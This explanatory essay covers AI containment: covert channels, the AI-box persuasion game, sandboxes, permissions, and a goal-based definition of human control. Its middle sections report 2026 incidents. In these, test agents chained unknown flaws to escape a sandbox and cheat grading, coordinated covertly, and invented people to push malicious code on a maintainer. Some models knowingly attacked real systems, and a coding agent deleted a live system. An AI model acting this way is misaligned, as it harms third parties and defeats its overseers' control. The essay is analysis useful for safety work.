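# Why containing AI in a box does not secure human control, and what keeping control of one's own affairs requires

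## What is an AI box, and why was it expected to give control?

An AI box is a closed computing environment that keeps an AI system from affecting the world except through a few channels its operators have chosen. Researchers call the practice boxing, or containment. Computer scientists worked on a version of it for ordinary programs in the early 1970s. In the 1990s and 2000s, people who worried about machines more intelligent than humans took it up as a way to keep such a machine from doing harm.

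A box is easiest to describe by its channels. Some carry information in, such as training data, questions, and any files or sensors the system can read. Others carry information out, which may be pages of text or only a yes or no. The system may also be able to operate some things directly, such as a network connection, a bank account or a robot arm. A strict box tightly restricts information in both directions and gives the system nothing to operate. A looser one might contain a copy of much of the internet and offer a chat window, but still block every outgoing connection. Restricting the information that goes in probably protects less than one would think, because a very capable system may infer a lot from a little.

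### The confinement problem

The security version of the question comes from Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who can use somebody else's program only by giving it confidential data, and asked how the customer can make sure that the program does not pass the data on to its owner.

Blocking the obvious routes, such as a file that the owner picks up later, is fairly easy. Lampson's other examples are harder to block. The owner has to see the bill for the service, so the program can encode a few bits of the data in the amount. Some systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. On such a system, the confined program can open and close a file in a pattern, and an accomplice outside can read the message bit by bit by repeatedly trying to open the same file. The program can also vary how hard it works the machine,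 and anyone watching the machine's performance can decode the variations. Lampson called this last kind of route a *covert channel*, because it was never meant to carry information at all. Such a channel may be slow and noisy, but a suitable code can get the message through as long as the program has any effect on the machine.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of these leaks. Lampson called this total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. In his workable alternative, the customer has a trusted operating system, and the customer, not the program, decides what goes into the remaining channels. For the bill, that means working out the price in advance from a published formula. Where this is too burdensome, the customer can settle for a cap on how many bits leak. Lampson also doubted that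 anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Lampson's problem, though, deliberately leaves one channel open, since the confined program may tell its own customer anything. In 1973 it was reasonable to set this channel aside, because a customer who got wrong answers at least had them as evidence. With an AI system that knows more than its customer, this is the channel to worry about, and Lampson's remedy does not cover it. The remedy relies on the customer working out beforehand what the output should be, which is possible for a bill but not for an answer the customer needs the system to provide.

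### Gatekeepers and oracles

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made roughly this objection in 1993. He argued that if you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could surely come up with advice, over some years of your own time, that would help them and incidentally set you free.

In 2002, Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, turned the objection into a game. He was answering a proposal to keep an AI in sealed hardware with a single line to its programmers. He replied that the programmers are part of the security system, and that people are not secure. In the game, he played the AI, and someone who believed a box could contain an AI played the gatekeeper. They typed to each other in private for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none, and would receive $10 for holding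 out ($20 in the second game). Both gatekeepers let him out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported three more games for higher stakes. He won the first and lost the other two.

Three wins in five games is weak evidence. The players kept the conversations secret, the gatekeepers were volunteers, and the "AI" was one unusually determined human. Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". They don't show how often a real system would talk its way out, but they do count against the confident claim that a person who has firmly resolved to say no will keep saying no. The games also tested only gatekeepers who decided alone. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee, which would be closer to how a careful organisation would work, but left them for others to try.

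In the most developed version of the box, the AI stays inside and acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) called such a system an Oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box*. They examined various methods of controlling one and found difficulties with each. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

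These people saw a box as only part of the solution. Even the sealed-hardware proposal kept the AI inside only until its makers were convinced it was safe. In *Re: Passive AI*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom treated an oracle as a first step. A wise user could ask it questions that made the later steps safer, including how to solve the problems that worried its users. He also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly, world-transforming AI straight away. Researchers in that period wrote a great deal about whether an AI could get out of its box, but much less about whether people would be in a good position if it never did.

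### Limiting what an AI can do, or shaping what it wants

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, treated boxing as part of a larger scheme in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book's central difficulty is the control problem, which Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, describes as the problem engineers have when they create a superintelligence, or rather its precursor. The precursor stage matters because a machine that is already superintelligent may have such an advantage over people that nobody can constrain it any more, according to a summary of the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

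Bostrom divided the possible solutions into two families. *Capability control* limits what the AI can do. *Motivation selection* shapes what it wants, so that it pursues goals that are in people's interest. The second family now mostly goes by the name of AI alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend. Boxing belongs to the first, and *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists it alongside several relatives:

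- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation pays, much as punishment and reputation do among people.
- Stunting holds down the AI's abilities or its information. The hard part is to weaken a system enough to make it safe and still have something worth using.
- Tripwires are tests that the AI does not know about. If it crosses some line, its operators shut it down.

Boxing is attractive compared with motivation selection because it seems to require no knowledge of the AI's goals. To align a system, its makers have to work out what they want, get the system to adopt it, and then find out whether it has. Watching the system may not settle that last question, because a system with bad goals has every reason to behave well while people are checking. A box appears to avoid all of this. A laboratory contains a dangerous virus with airlocks and filters, which work the same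 way for every virus of that size. Similarly, the walls of an AI box would be equally strong whether the system was friendly, hostile, or built by people who had made a mistake in specifying its task. Engineers also already knew a good deal about building such walls, but next to nothing about giving a machine values.

Some readers thought Bostrom's precautions were overdone. The science writer Brian Clegg, quoted in the reading-group notes, wanted more attention given to simply cutting the AI's power, at the power station if necessary.

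Bostrom recommended capability control only as a supplement to motivation selection. The reading-group notes suggest thinking of it as temporary, because boxing seems to stall a powerful AI without giving people a safe way to use it fully, and meanwhile somebody less careful may build one without a box. But according to the same notes, this could be too pessimistic. A contained AI might be almost as useful as a trustworthy one, or at least useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation.

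### The price of a useful box

Containing an AI completely makes it useless. To benefit from it, somebody has to read its output and do something differently because of it, and the AI has then affected the world.

The natural response is to make the output very small. An oracle that can answer only yes or no emits one bit per question, which leaves it no room to make a persuasive argument. Such small outputs can still be useful, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from more than a million. But a small message can have a large effect. If a health service asks its boxed system whether a new drug is safe enough to give to everyone over sixty, the one-bit answer will affect millions of people. Counting bits made sense for Lampson's customer, who was afraid of losing secrets, because a channel that carries less data leaks fewer secrets, but it makes much less sense as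 a way to limit influence.

Some kinds of output avoid this problem, or almost avoid it. If a separate, simple program can check every step of an AI's mathematical proof, nobody has to trust the AI about whether the proof is right. Most questions people want help with can't be checked this way. Whether to approve a drug, hire an applicant or sign a treaty depends on evidence and judgement that the person asking can only partly check, which is usually why they want help.

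Influence is not harmful in itself, since people consult an adviser in order to be influenced by good advice. But a box cannot separate good advice from bad. Whether an answer helps or misleads depends on the AI's goals and on how well its readers can check it. The box has to let answers out, so containing the AI does not remove the need to ask what its goals are.

### From the box to the agent

An oracle leaves people to act on its answers, but much of today's AI takes actions itself. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions, as well as answering questions. A typical agent is built around a language model, which produces text. Surrounding software finds the commands in that text, such as opening a file, running a test or sending a message. It carries them out and returns the results to the model, which produces the next command.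 This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

Developers contain agents with tools that come quite directly from the box. A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment in which a program runs with restricted access. It might contain copies of some files and a limited amount of memory, with no connection to the network. A *permission* is a rule about what the agent may do, such as which folders it can read, whether it may send email or only draft it, and which steps need a person's approval. Lampson would have been familiar with both. He took it as known that one program can set up a controlled environment to run another program it does not trust, and he advised a cautious customer to grant access only to what the job needs.

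The purpose of the openings has changed. Suppose a firm asks an agent to repair a fault in its billing software. The agent works on a copy of the code in a sandbox, and an engineer reviews each repair before it goes live, so nothing the agent breaks there affects customers. After a few months of good repairs, the reviews start to look like a waste of time, and the firm lets the agent publish its own fixes. The sandbox is as secure as before, but the firm has given the agent the power to change what every customer pays. Sandboxes do also fail, as several did in 2026, but an agent's work can reach a great many people without any such failure.

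Boxes, sandboxes and permissions are all meant to give people control over AI, which is the ability to constrain, correct or stop an AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from being in control of one's own affairs, which means setting goals and achieving them. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so still goes hungry.

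## Why is a box not enough for AI that is put to work?

A firm that employs an AI agent has to let it reach something, whether that is a code repository, a mailbox or a customer database. The argument against relying on containment starts there:

1. AI is increasingly valuable for what it does on people's behalf.
2. To act on people's behalf, an AI system needs access to their files, accounts and tools.
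3. It can do a lot of harm through access that people gave it.
4. Its advice and other content affect people even if it can touch nothing else.
5. So even a perfect box would leave many losses of control untouched.

The last line, where "control" means control of one's own affairs, follows from the others. The argument does not depend on an AI escaping or having bad goals.

### Acting requires access

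Firms pay for AI agents because they get work done without supervision. Fortune (2026) gave this reason when Meta launched a coding agent in August 2026, and counted such agents among the first AI products that companies would pay meaningful money for.

The tasks are also getting longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR has found that it doubles in a matter of months. A model that succeeds half the time is still some way from being as reliable as an employee who can work unsupervised. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the figures are better evidence about coding than about running a clinic's appointments.

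An agent on a long task may run hundreds of commands, and few people want to approve each one. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a 2025 Understanding AI essay that mostly defends sandboxes, describes its writer's experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for permission before running anything potentially harmful. The writer often couldn't tell what a command was for, got annoyed at the repeated requests, and gave blanket permission for many common commands.

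Even researchers who set out to isolate AI systems end up giving them some access to the outside. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents open internet access during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, partly so that they could download tools, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company cut many of its test agents off from the internet but let them use an internal service for installing software. There was a good reason for the access in both cases, but it turned out to matter a great deal.

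About fifteen years ago, sceptics about AI risk said that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of the superintelligence-risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, replies that developers won't keep it boxed. One could once reasonably dispute that prediction, but companies now sell AI products designed to act with that kind of freedom.

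An agent's access can be kept narrow, though. Lampson advised granting only the access a job needs, which security engineers now call the principle of least privilege. Understanding AI points out that this is easier with agents than with employees, because a firm can start a separate copy of the agent for each task and give it only that task's files. An agent that writes code, for example, often needs no real customer data. The principle stops helping when the task itself is to change something people depend on, because an agent that is able to issue refunds is also able to issue wrong ones.

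### Harm through access that people gave

The best-known example is from December 2025, when an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, was using an AI coding agent called Kiro. The Financial Times reported that the agent decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage. The Decoder reported both this account and Amazon's reply. Chin and colleagues cite the case several times. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they call it "a major regional outage of AWS" that brought down the services relying on it, and elsewhere they write that it "resulted in global systems going down".

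Amazon describes a much smaller incident. It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. It also says that computing, storage and databases kept running and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Amazon has a motive to play the incident down, since it sells agentic tools to its customers, as GeekWire noted. But its claims about the scope are specific, and many outsiders would have noticed a worldwide AWS failure. "Global" looks wrong, and "regional" is right only in the sense that one service failed in one region. The length of the outage is harder to judge, because Amazon calls it brief and gives no figure.

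Amazon also disputes the cause. It blames "user error", meaning misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. This seems only half right, because an ordinary tool deletes a system when somebody tells it to, whereas according to the Financial Times the agent chose deletion as its way of doing the job. Still, Amazon's explanation limits what the incident can prove. Kiro did the damage with valid credentials and without escaping its box, but if the engineer's permissions were wider than anyone had intended, a tighter box would have prevented the outage. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which checks the people who grant access as well as the tools that use it.

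AISI's tests in July 2026 are better evidence. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks 122 times in all, using seven models. To find out the most the models could do, the testers left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

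In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because somebody was vigilant rather than because a technical barrier prevented it.

The agents in these tests used an internet connection that the testers had opened for them. None broke out of its sandbox or tried to. But they had permission to attack only the simulated networks, as OpenAI (2026) explained in its statement on the tests. An internet connection doesn't enforce that limit, because the same connection that carries a software download can also carry a message to a stranger.

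AISI cautioned that the events were few, the conditions were unusual, and the investigators couldn't tell when, or whether, the agents had recognized that their targets were real. It also noted that a mistake in the instructions for some runs made the task look impossible by legitimate means, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people, because it hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models.

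Better containment would have prevented much of this. AISI already had finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into these tests, so that an agent can fetch its tools without reaching anyone else. Such controls offer less complete protection when an agent's job is to contribute to open-source projects, because the agent needs a channel to the maintainers and can use it to send them bad code.

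### Advice and content

A box also does little to limit what people do with what an AI tells them. At Meta, an AI agent gave an employee inaccurate technical advice, and for almost two hours employees had unauthorised access to company and user data, as Bonifield reported in *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*. If the damage came through the employee's own permissions, as this account implies, then removing all of the agent's permissions would not have prevented it, because the agent only had to give a wrong answer that somebody believed.

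Content can also affect people who never asked for it. Chin and colleagues describe how AI has made it easy to mass-produce low-quality scientific papers, which have overwhelmed the people who moderate submissions. One large open-access archive responded by refusing review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review elsewhere. A researcher with a good survey now has to wait longer to share it. No AI system needed access to the archive for this to happen, since human authors could submit the papers themselves, even if the model that wrote them ran in an excellent sandbox.

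AI content can affect people without reducing their control. A correct answer from the same agent would have helped the Meta employee do the job, and many people reach goals with AI advice that they would have missed without it. So the fourth premise, that content affects people even when an AI can touch nothing else, shows that people can lose control this way, but not how often they do.

A House of Lords Library briefing distinguishes two ways in which people might lose control to AI. In one, AI systems actively undermine human control. In the other, competition gives organisations an incentive to automate more than they can properly oversee. A box is a defence against the first but not the second, where the AI systems aren't trying to get out and the organisation itself gives them access.

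Chin and colleagues make a similar general distinction between the "preservation of human control" and "constraining AI". In their view, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Applying this to boxes goes a small step beyond their argument. However well a box constrained the AI, the moderators' workload would be the same.

### How well have the boxes held?

So far the argument has granted that the box works. In the summer of 2026 several AI developers disclosed that theirs had not.

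OpenAI came first, announcing on 21 July that models under test had broken out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, that the models did this to cheat on the test. According to the fuller account OpenAI published in August, most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had never intended to release. Its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

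OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up. Agents that should have been working separately found ways to communicate, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They also adopted one another's goals, although some looked at what the others were doing and declined to join in. Most already had the answers they were after but kept going because they expected the grading software to check how they had solved the tasks. It didn't, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

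OpenAI had tested this sandbox beforehand, but the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws in the service they used to install software. The sandbox therefore failed at an opening its builders had left for legitimate work. One team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not learn how significant this was. OpenAI already used software to monitor the models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but had not switched it on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

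After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the model, paused some of its training, and began building more isolated sandboxes. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In a later experiment, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company made these estimates in hindsight, so they may somewhat overstate how well the safeguards work. They still suggest that much of the protection in normal use comes from safeguards other than containment.

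The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments.

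The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise, but they responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 at one point reasoned correctly that it might be about to attack the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic found the pattern encouraging, but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

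Similar disclosures followed in August. Meta said one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after Irregular mistakenly left it with internet access, Shepparton News reported. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) then wrote to question Meta's sandboxing and how the company authorises reduced safeguards during tests. OpenAI also reported that a model in Irregular's environment had broken into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

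These should not count as three independent failures, because Irregular ran the test environments in all three disclosures, as ComplexDiscovery pointed out. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces everything to one evaluation scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. In both accounts, though, the common cause was a connection that should have been closed.

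The public list of such incidents is probably incomplete, however. Google learned in July that its Gemini model had got into real companies' systems, but disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to Willison (2026). Google explained that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it found that the company was real. That may well be a fair description, but it also means that outsiders hear about such events when a developer thinks they are worth mentioning.

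### The case for sandboxes

Most agents are updating spreadsheets and fixing bugs, not hunting for security flaws with their safeguards off, and Understanding AI makes a good case for ordinary precautions with them. The agent works in a sandbox where it can't affect anything else, and if the result is bad, the user deletes that copy and tries again. Before any code goes live, automated tests check it and an experienced developer reads it. The company might release it to one percent of users first. The company also keeps a record of every change, so it can quickly go back to the previous version. Software firms developed these precautions to catch human programmers' mistakes, and they need little change to work for agents.

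The same pattern of proposing, reviewing and then carrying out a plan is common outside software. An AI might draw up a blueprint for a factory in five minutes, but building the factory would still take months, so a few weeks of review would add relatively little delay. The essay uses this to respond to a 2024 warning from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two prominent AI researchers, that competition could force organisations to cut back on human checks. Banks and hospitals could already move faster by checking less, but they choose not to because a serious mistake would hurt them more than the delay.

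This is a persuasive answer for factories and banks. It is weaker where the work is quick and each mistake is small, as in customer service, because delay may do more harm there than the mistakes. AISI's experience suggests another weakness, unrelated to competition. Even a careful organisation can keep following a precaution it designed for earlier, less capable models. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

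Restoring the previous version also works better for some things than for others. A company can restore old code in minutes, but it can't make a stranger forget a message or recover data that somebody has already copied. After its incident, AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had interacted with, which was all anyone could do about the messages.

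More importantly, review and rollback are separate from containment. A sandbox keeps an agent's work away from the world until somebody has reviewed it. The rest of the protection depends on the reviewer noticing what is wrong, and people often fail to, for reasons that have little to do with the sandbox. The essay is best read as a defence of good management, of which the sandbox is one part, and read that way it supports the view that a box is not enough.

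Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that a sandbox works only as long as the AI can't hack its way out. The essay expresses doubt about superintelligence, which in 2025 may have seemed to settle the matter. The Hugging Face incident showed that an AI can get out without being superintelligent. The model responsible was similar in scale to one OpenAI was already selling. But because OpenAI had removed safeguards that its customers' agents run with and had set the model to find security flaws, the incident is rather little evidence of the risks to a firm using a spreadsheet agent.

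Some attribute the failures of 2026 mostly to misconfiguration. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. OpenAI stressed that its model in Irregular's environment had not needed a sophisticated escape, and Amazon says much the same about Kiro. The published accounts support this explanation for those cases, which is good news because people know how to check whether a connection is closed. In TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, security executive Ilia Kolochenko of ImmuniWeb called Anthropic's disclosure an "unimpressive marketing move". That seems unlikely, since the disclosure includes a model that knowingly went on attacking a real company.

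But misconfiguration doesn't explain the Hugging Face incident, where the agents found flaws in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. In the other cases, a wrong setting still counts as a failure of the sandbox, because a sandbox consists largely of settings that people choose. A mistake such as a forgotten internet connection mattered much less when the model could do little with it. Anthropic makes a related point about its own test environments, which had looked low-risk because everything inside them was fictional. With a capable enough agent inside, such an environment is dangerous even if it holds nothing worth stealing.

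### What a box is still for

Containment matters most in the kind of test that went wrong. To learn the most that a model can do, testers switch off the filters and monitors that would protect the public in normal use, leaving little protection except the box. Anthropic says that testing in this way is safe only with proper containment. AISI now says that testers should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside. Nathaniel Jones, of the security firm Darktrace, made the same point about agents in general, telling TechRadar that the surrounding infrastructure has to enforce the limits.

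People still need a box even if it is not enough, and a careful box is better than a careless one. Irregular's test environments would have caused no trouble if their connection had been closed, and Kiro would probably have caused none with narrower permissions. A box can also be insufficient without usually failing. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, but most of those runs presumably had no open connection, so the ratio doesn't show how models behave when they have one.

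A firm can lose control of its affairs even if the box works perfectly. The firm whose agent publishes its own fixes to the billing software could have a sandbox that never leaks and permissions that are exactly what it intended, and the agent could still misread a tax rule and overcharge every customer. If the engineers who understood the billing have left by then, the firm may not find out until customers complain, and may not be able to correct the error when they do. It has then lost control of its billing, and tightening the sandbox would only stop the agent from doing the work.

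Containment would be the right choice for some systems. Although Chin and colleagues emphasize people's control of their own affairs, they recommend something close to containment when nobody can reliably verify that a highly capable AI's goals fit human ones. They would withhold the capability and autonomy it would need to affect humanity irreversibly.

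## What does it mean to be in control of one's own affairs?

The firm whose agent overcharged its customers lost control of its billing, although it could have switched the agent off at any time. Explaining what it lost requires a definition of control that starts from what people want. Chin and colleagues propose defining control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion.

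### The definition, clause by clause

A *goal* here is a desired state of the world, or a set of states, any of which would do. Someone who wants an office kept within 2°C of 20°C is content with any temperature from 18°C to 22°C. Goals can be much vaguer. An artist may want to make a good painting, and a mathematician may want to prove a theorem without having one in mind. A goal doesn't even have to be stated. Nobody formally gave mathematics the aim of discovering mathematical truths, but outsiders can infer it from what mathematicians do.

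*Plausibly attainable* excludes physically impossible goals, such as faster-than-light travel. More often, the limit depends on a person's position and resources, and it can change over time. Sending someone to the moon, for example, did not become a plausible goal until the middle of the twentieth century. The clause requires only plausibility, so people who are in control will still fail at some of what they attempt.

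The phrase *not a foregone conclusion* excludes events like tomorrow's sunrise, which people can rely on but nobody controls, because it would happen whatever they did. Chin and colleagues require that someone or something is acting to bring the goal about, but this doesn't have to be the person who set the goal. A homeowner asleep in a house with a working heating system still counts as being in control. Handing work to a helper, whether a thermostat or an AI agent, therefore does not in itself give up control.

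The words *reliably achieved* rule out winning the lottery. Someone can win without cheating, but nobody can do so dependably, so a winner was lucky rather than in control. How much reliability is enough depends on the goal and on who sets it. An engineer may require a machine to be in working order 95% of the time, while a traveller may mean to arrive unless something extraordinary happens. Chin and colleagues deliberately set no universal threshold. This seems right for a definition that has to cover both power stations and school teachers, but it means two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether somebody is in control.

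A thermostat shows how the clauses work together. An office left alone in winter drifts towards the outdoor temperature, so 20°C is not guaranteed. With a thermostat and a strong enough heater, the owner can keep it at 20°C on nearly every working day. We can express this in terms of probability, although Chin and colleagues don't. Let *p*(*g*, *s*) be the probability that system *s* brings about goal *g*, and let *p*(*g*, nothing) be the probability that *g* comes about if nobody and nothing acts to achieve it.

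- For the sunrise, *p*(*g*, nothing) is already close to 1.
- For the lottery, *p*(*g*, *s*) is tiny for every honest *s*.
- For the heated office, *p*(*g*, nothing) is low and *p*(*g*, *s*) is high, so the owner is in control of the temperature.

On a mild day the office would stay comfortable with the heating off, so the comparison has to cover the whole range of weather the office is likely to get.

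### Entity, goal and system

Chin and colleagues distinguish the *entity*, which sets a goal, from the *system* it uses to achieve that goal. An entity can be a person, a firm, a state, or a loose group such as a research community. A system can include people, rules and machines, and may have developed without anyone designing it. The authors use words like "want" in a functional sense, so a corporation can want profit without being conscious. For the same reason, they are willing to treat an AI agent as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. A thermostat is only a system, since people choose the temperature.

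The entity and the system can overlap. When the United States set the goal of putting a man on the moon, its government agencies became part of the system, along with many companies and, at the peak, up to 400,000 workers. A teacher who wants a class to learn the curriculum is also part of the system, because how well the students learn depends partly on what the teacher is like.

The main example is a delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time and at reasonable cost. Its system consists of trucks, drivers, schedules and pay. Each driver is also an entity, with personal goals and a smaller system, mainly a truck and a plan for the day. The company sets the route, but it doesn't steer, brake or decide how to lift a parcel. It influences these things indirectly, through rules and incentives such as a bonus for reaching a delivery target.

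The company can be in control of its deliveries on these terms, much as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. Its drivers don't need to share all its goals either. The company needn't care whether a driver wants to learn the guitar in the evenings, but it must care whether he wants to steal the load, because if the theft succeeds, the driver, not the company, was in control of the delivery. Commanding every part would not be enough for control, since a company that could dictate each turn of the wheel would still fail if it sent its trucks to the wrong addresses.

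### One goal, or goals in general

The formal version uses a function *f* that takes a goal and a system and returns yes or no:

*f*: {all goals} × {all systems} → {yes, no}

If *g* is a plausible goal and *s* has a high chance of achieving it, then *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. A yes does not guarantee success, since a driver with a sound truck and a sensible schedule may still be stopped by a landslide.

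Chin and colleagues use *f* to define two kinds of control. An entity is *in control of goal g* if some system *s* is available to it for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. An entity is *in control* in general if it only ever sets goals and chooses systems for which the answer is yes. Suppose the delivery company promises next-day delivery both in the city and on a remote island, but has no boat. It is in control of city deliveries, but it is not in control in general until it finds a boat or withdraws the island promise. An entity can also be in control of a goal without being in control of one of its sub-goals. If snow closes a road, the company may be unable to get a certain truck to a certain town by noon but still able to send the parcels by rail.

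Taken literally, the general version has odd results. A single overambitious goal would mean that an otherwise capable person is not in control. A patient in a coma would count as in control, because the patient sets no goals that could fail the test. Chin and colleagues clearly don't intend this, because elsewhere they give the comatose patient as an example of someone who has lost the ability to set goals. The formula therefore needs to be read with the verbal definition, which requires that ability. A person could also count as in control by wanting only what is easy to get, which is a more serious problem because it can happen to people who are conscious. Finally, *f* doesn't take the entity as an input, although whether a goal is plausible depends partly on who sets it.

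### Whose control, and at what level?

Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Their example is the *Titanic*, treated as a system for taking passengers to New York safely and in comfort. The iceberg ruptured five of the ship's watertight compartments. If it had ruptured only four, the crew would have lost control of those compartments, but the ship could have stayed afloat and probably sailed on. Even after the crew lost the ship, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have got everyone to New York, though late and cold. Instead, well over half the passengers died. The captain lost his ship and his life, while some survivors lost their belongings and were delayed but still achieved their higher goals of staying alive and reaching America.

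The level of a goal depends on whose goal it is. Hiring one more driver is routine for a delivery company, but getting the job may be one of the driver's biggest goals of the year. A goal's level can also change, as when a crisis turns finding food from an everyday errand into a strategic goal.

The question of who is in control matters most when people's goals conflict. A governing party that loses an election has lost control over whether it stays in power, but the voters who removed it have achieved what they wanted. A government can also increase its own control by reducing its citizens' control, for instance by restricting what they may say. But one party can lose control without another gaining it. If many companies depend on the same AI service and it fails, they can all lose control at once. So saying that "humans are in control" of some use of AI is not very informative unless one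 also says which humans, and what they control.

### Four conditions

According to Chin and colleagues, an entity needs four things to be in control:

1. **Goal setting:** the entity can keep setting plausible goals, and can change or drop them when circumstances change.
2. **A working control loop:** the system senses what is happening, decides what to do, acts, and then senses again.
3. **Requisite variety:** the system has enough capacity to counter the disturbances that would push it off course, a requirement known as Ashby's law.
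4. **Goal alignment:** the people and machines within the system pursue goals that contribute to the entity's own.

Goal setting is about choosing goals, and the other conditions are about achieving them. Chin and colleagues drew the conditions from management theory and from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines, organisms and organisations. They propose the conditions and illustrate them with cases, but they do not prove that exactly these four are necessary.

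They also admit that the conditions overlap. A tourist driving to the airport might meet heavy traffic and refuse to change route or rebook the flight. One could call this a failure to reset a goal, a bad decision within the control loop, or a sub-goal (catching this particular flight) that no longer serves the holiday. The list is more useful for finding ways to prevent a failure than for assigning it to a single type.

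### What others mean by "loss of control"

Most writers on AI use "loss of control" for something narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment based on wide consultation among experts, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. In February 2026 the experts saw early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control.

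*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gave a somewhat wider definition in August 2026. It includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where AI systems actively undermine it. But both definitions are about people losing control over the AI.

The overcharging firm falls outside both of them, because it can still switch its agent off. In the reverse case, an AI system copies itself onto servers nobody can reach and then does nothing anyone notices. This would be loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, but on Chin and colleagues' definition, people would have lost control only of the goals that depended on being able to stop the system. Keeping an AI system correctable is itself a goal, and if the system is very capable, most other goals may depend on it. The narrower definition therefore describes one case of the wider one, losing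 control of a particularly important goal.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a definition of "loss of control" that policymakers could use and found no agreement. In the car industry, the term can mean that a vehicle veers off the driver's intended path. In cybersecurity, it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. Some writers on AI reserve it for superintelligence, while a bill introduced in the US Senate would apply it to an AI system that acts contrary to its instructions.

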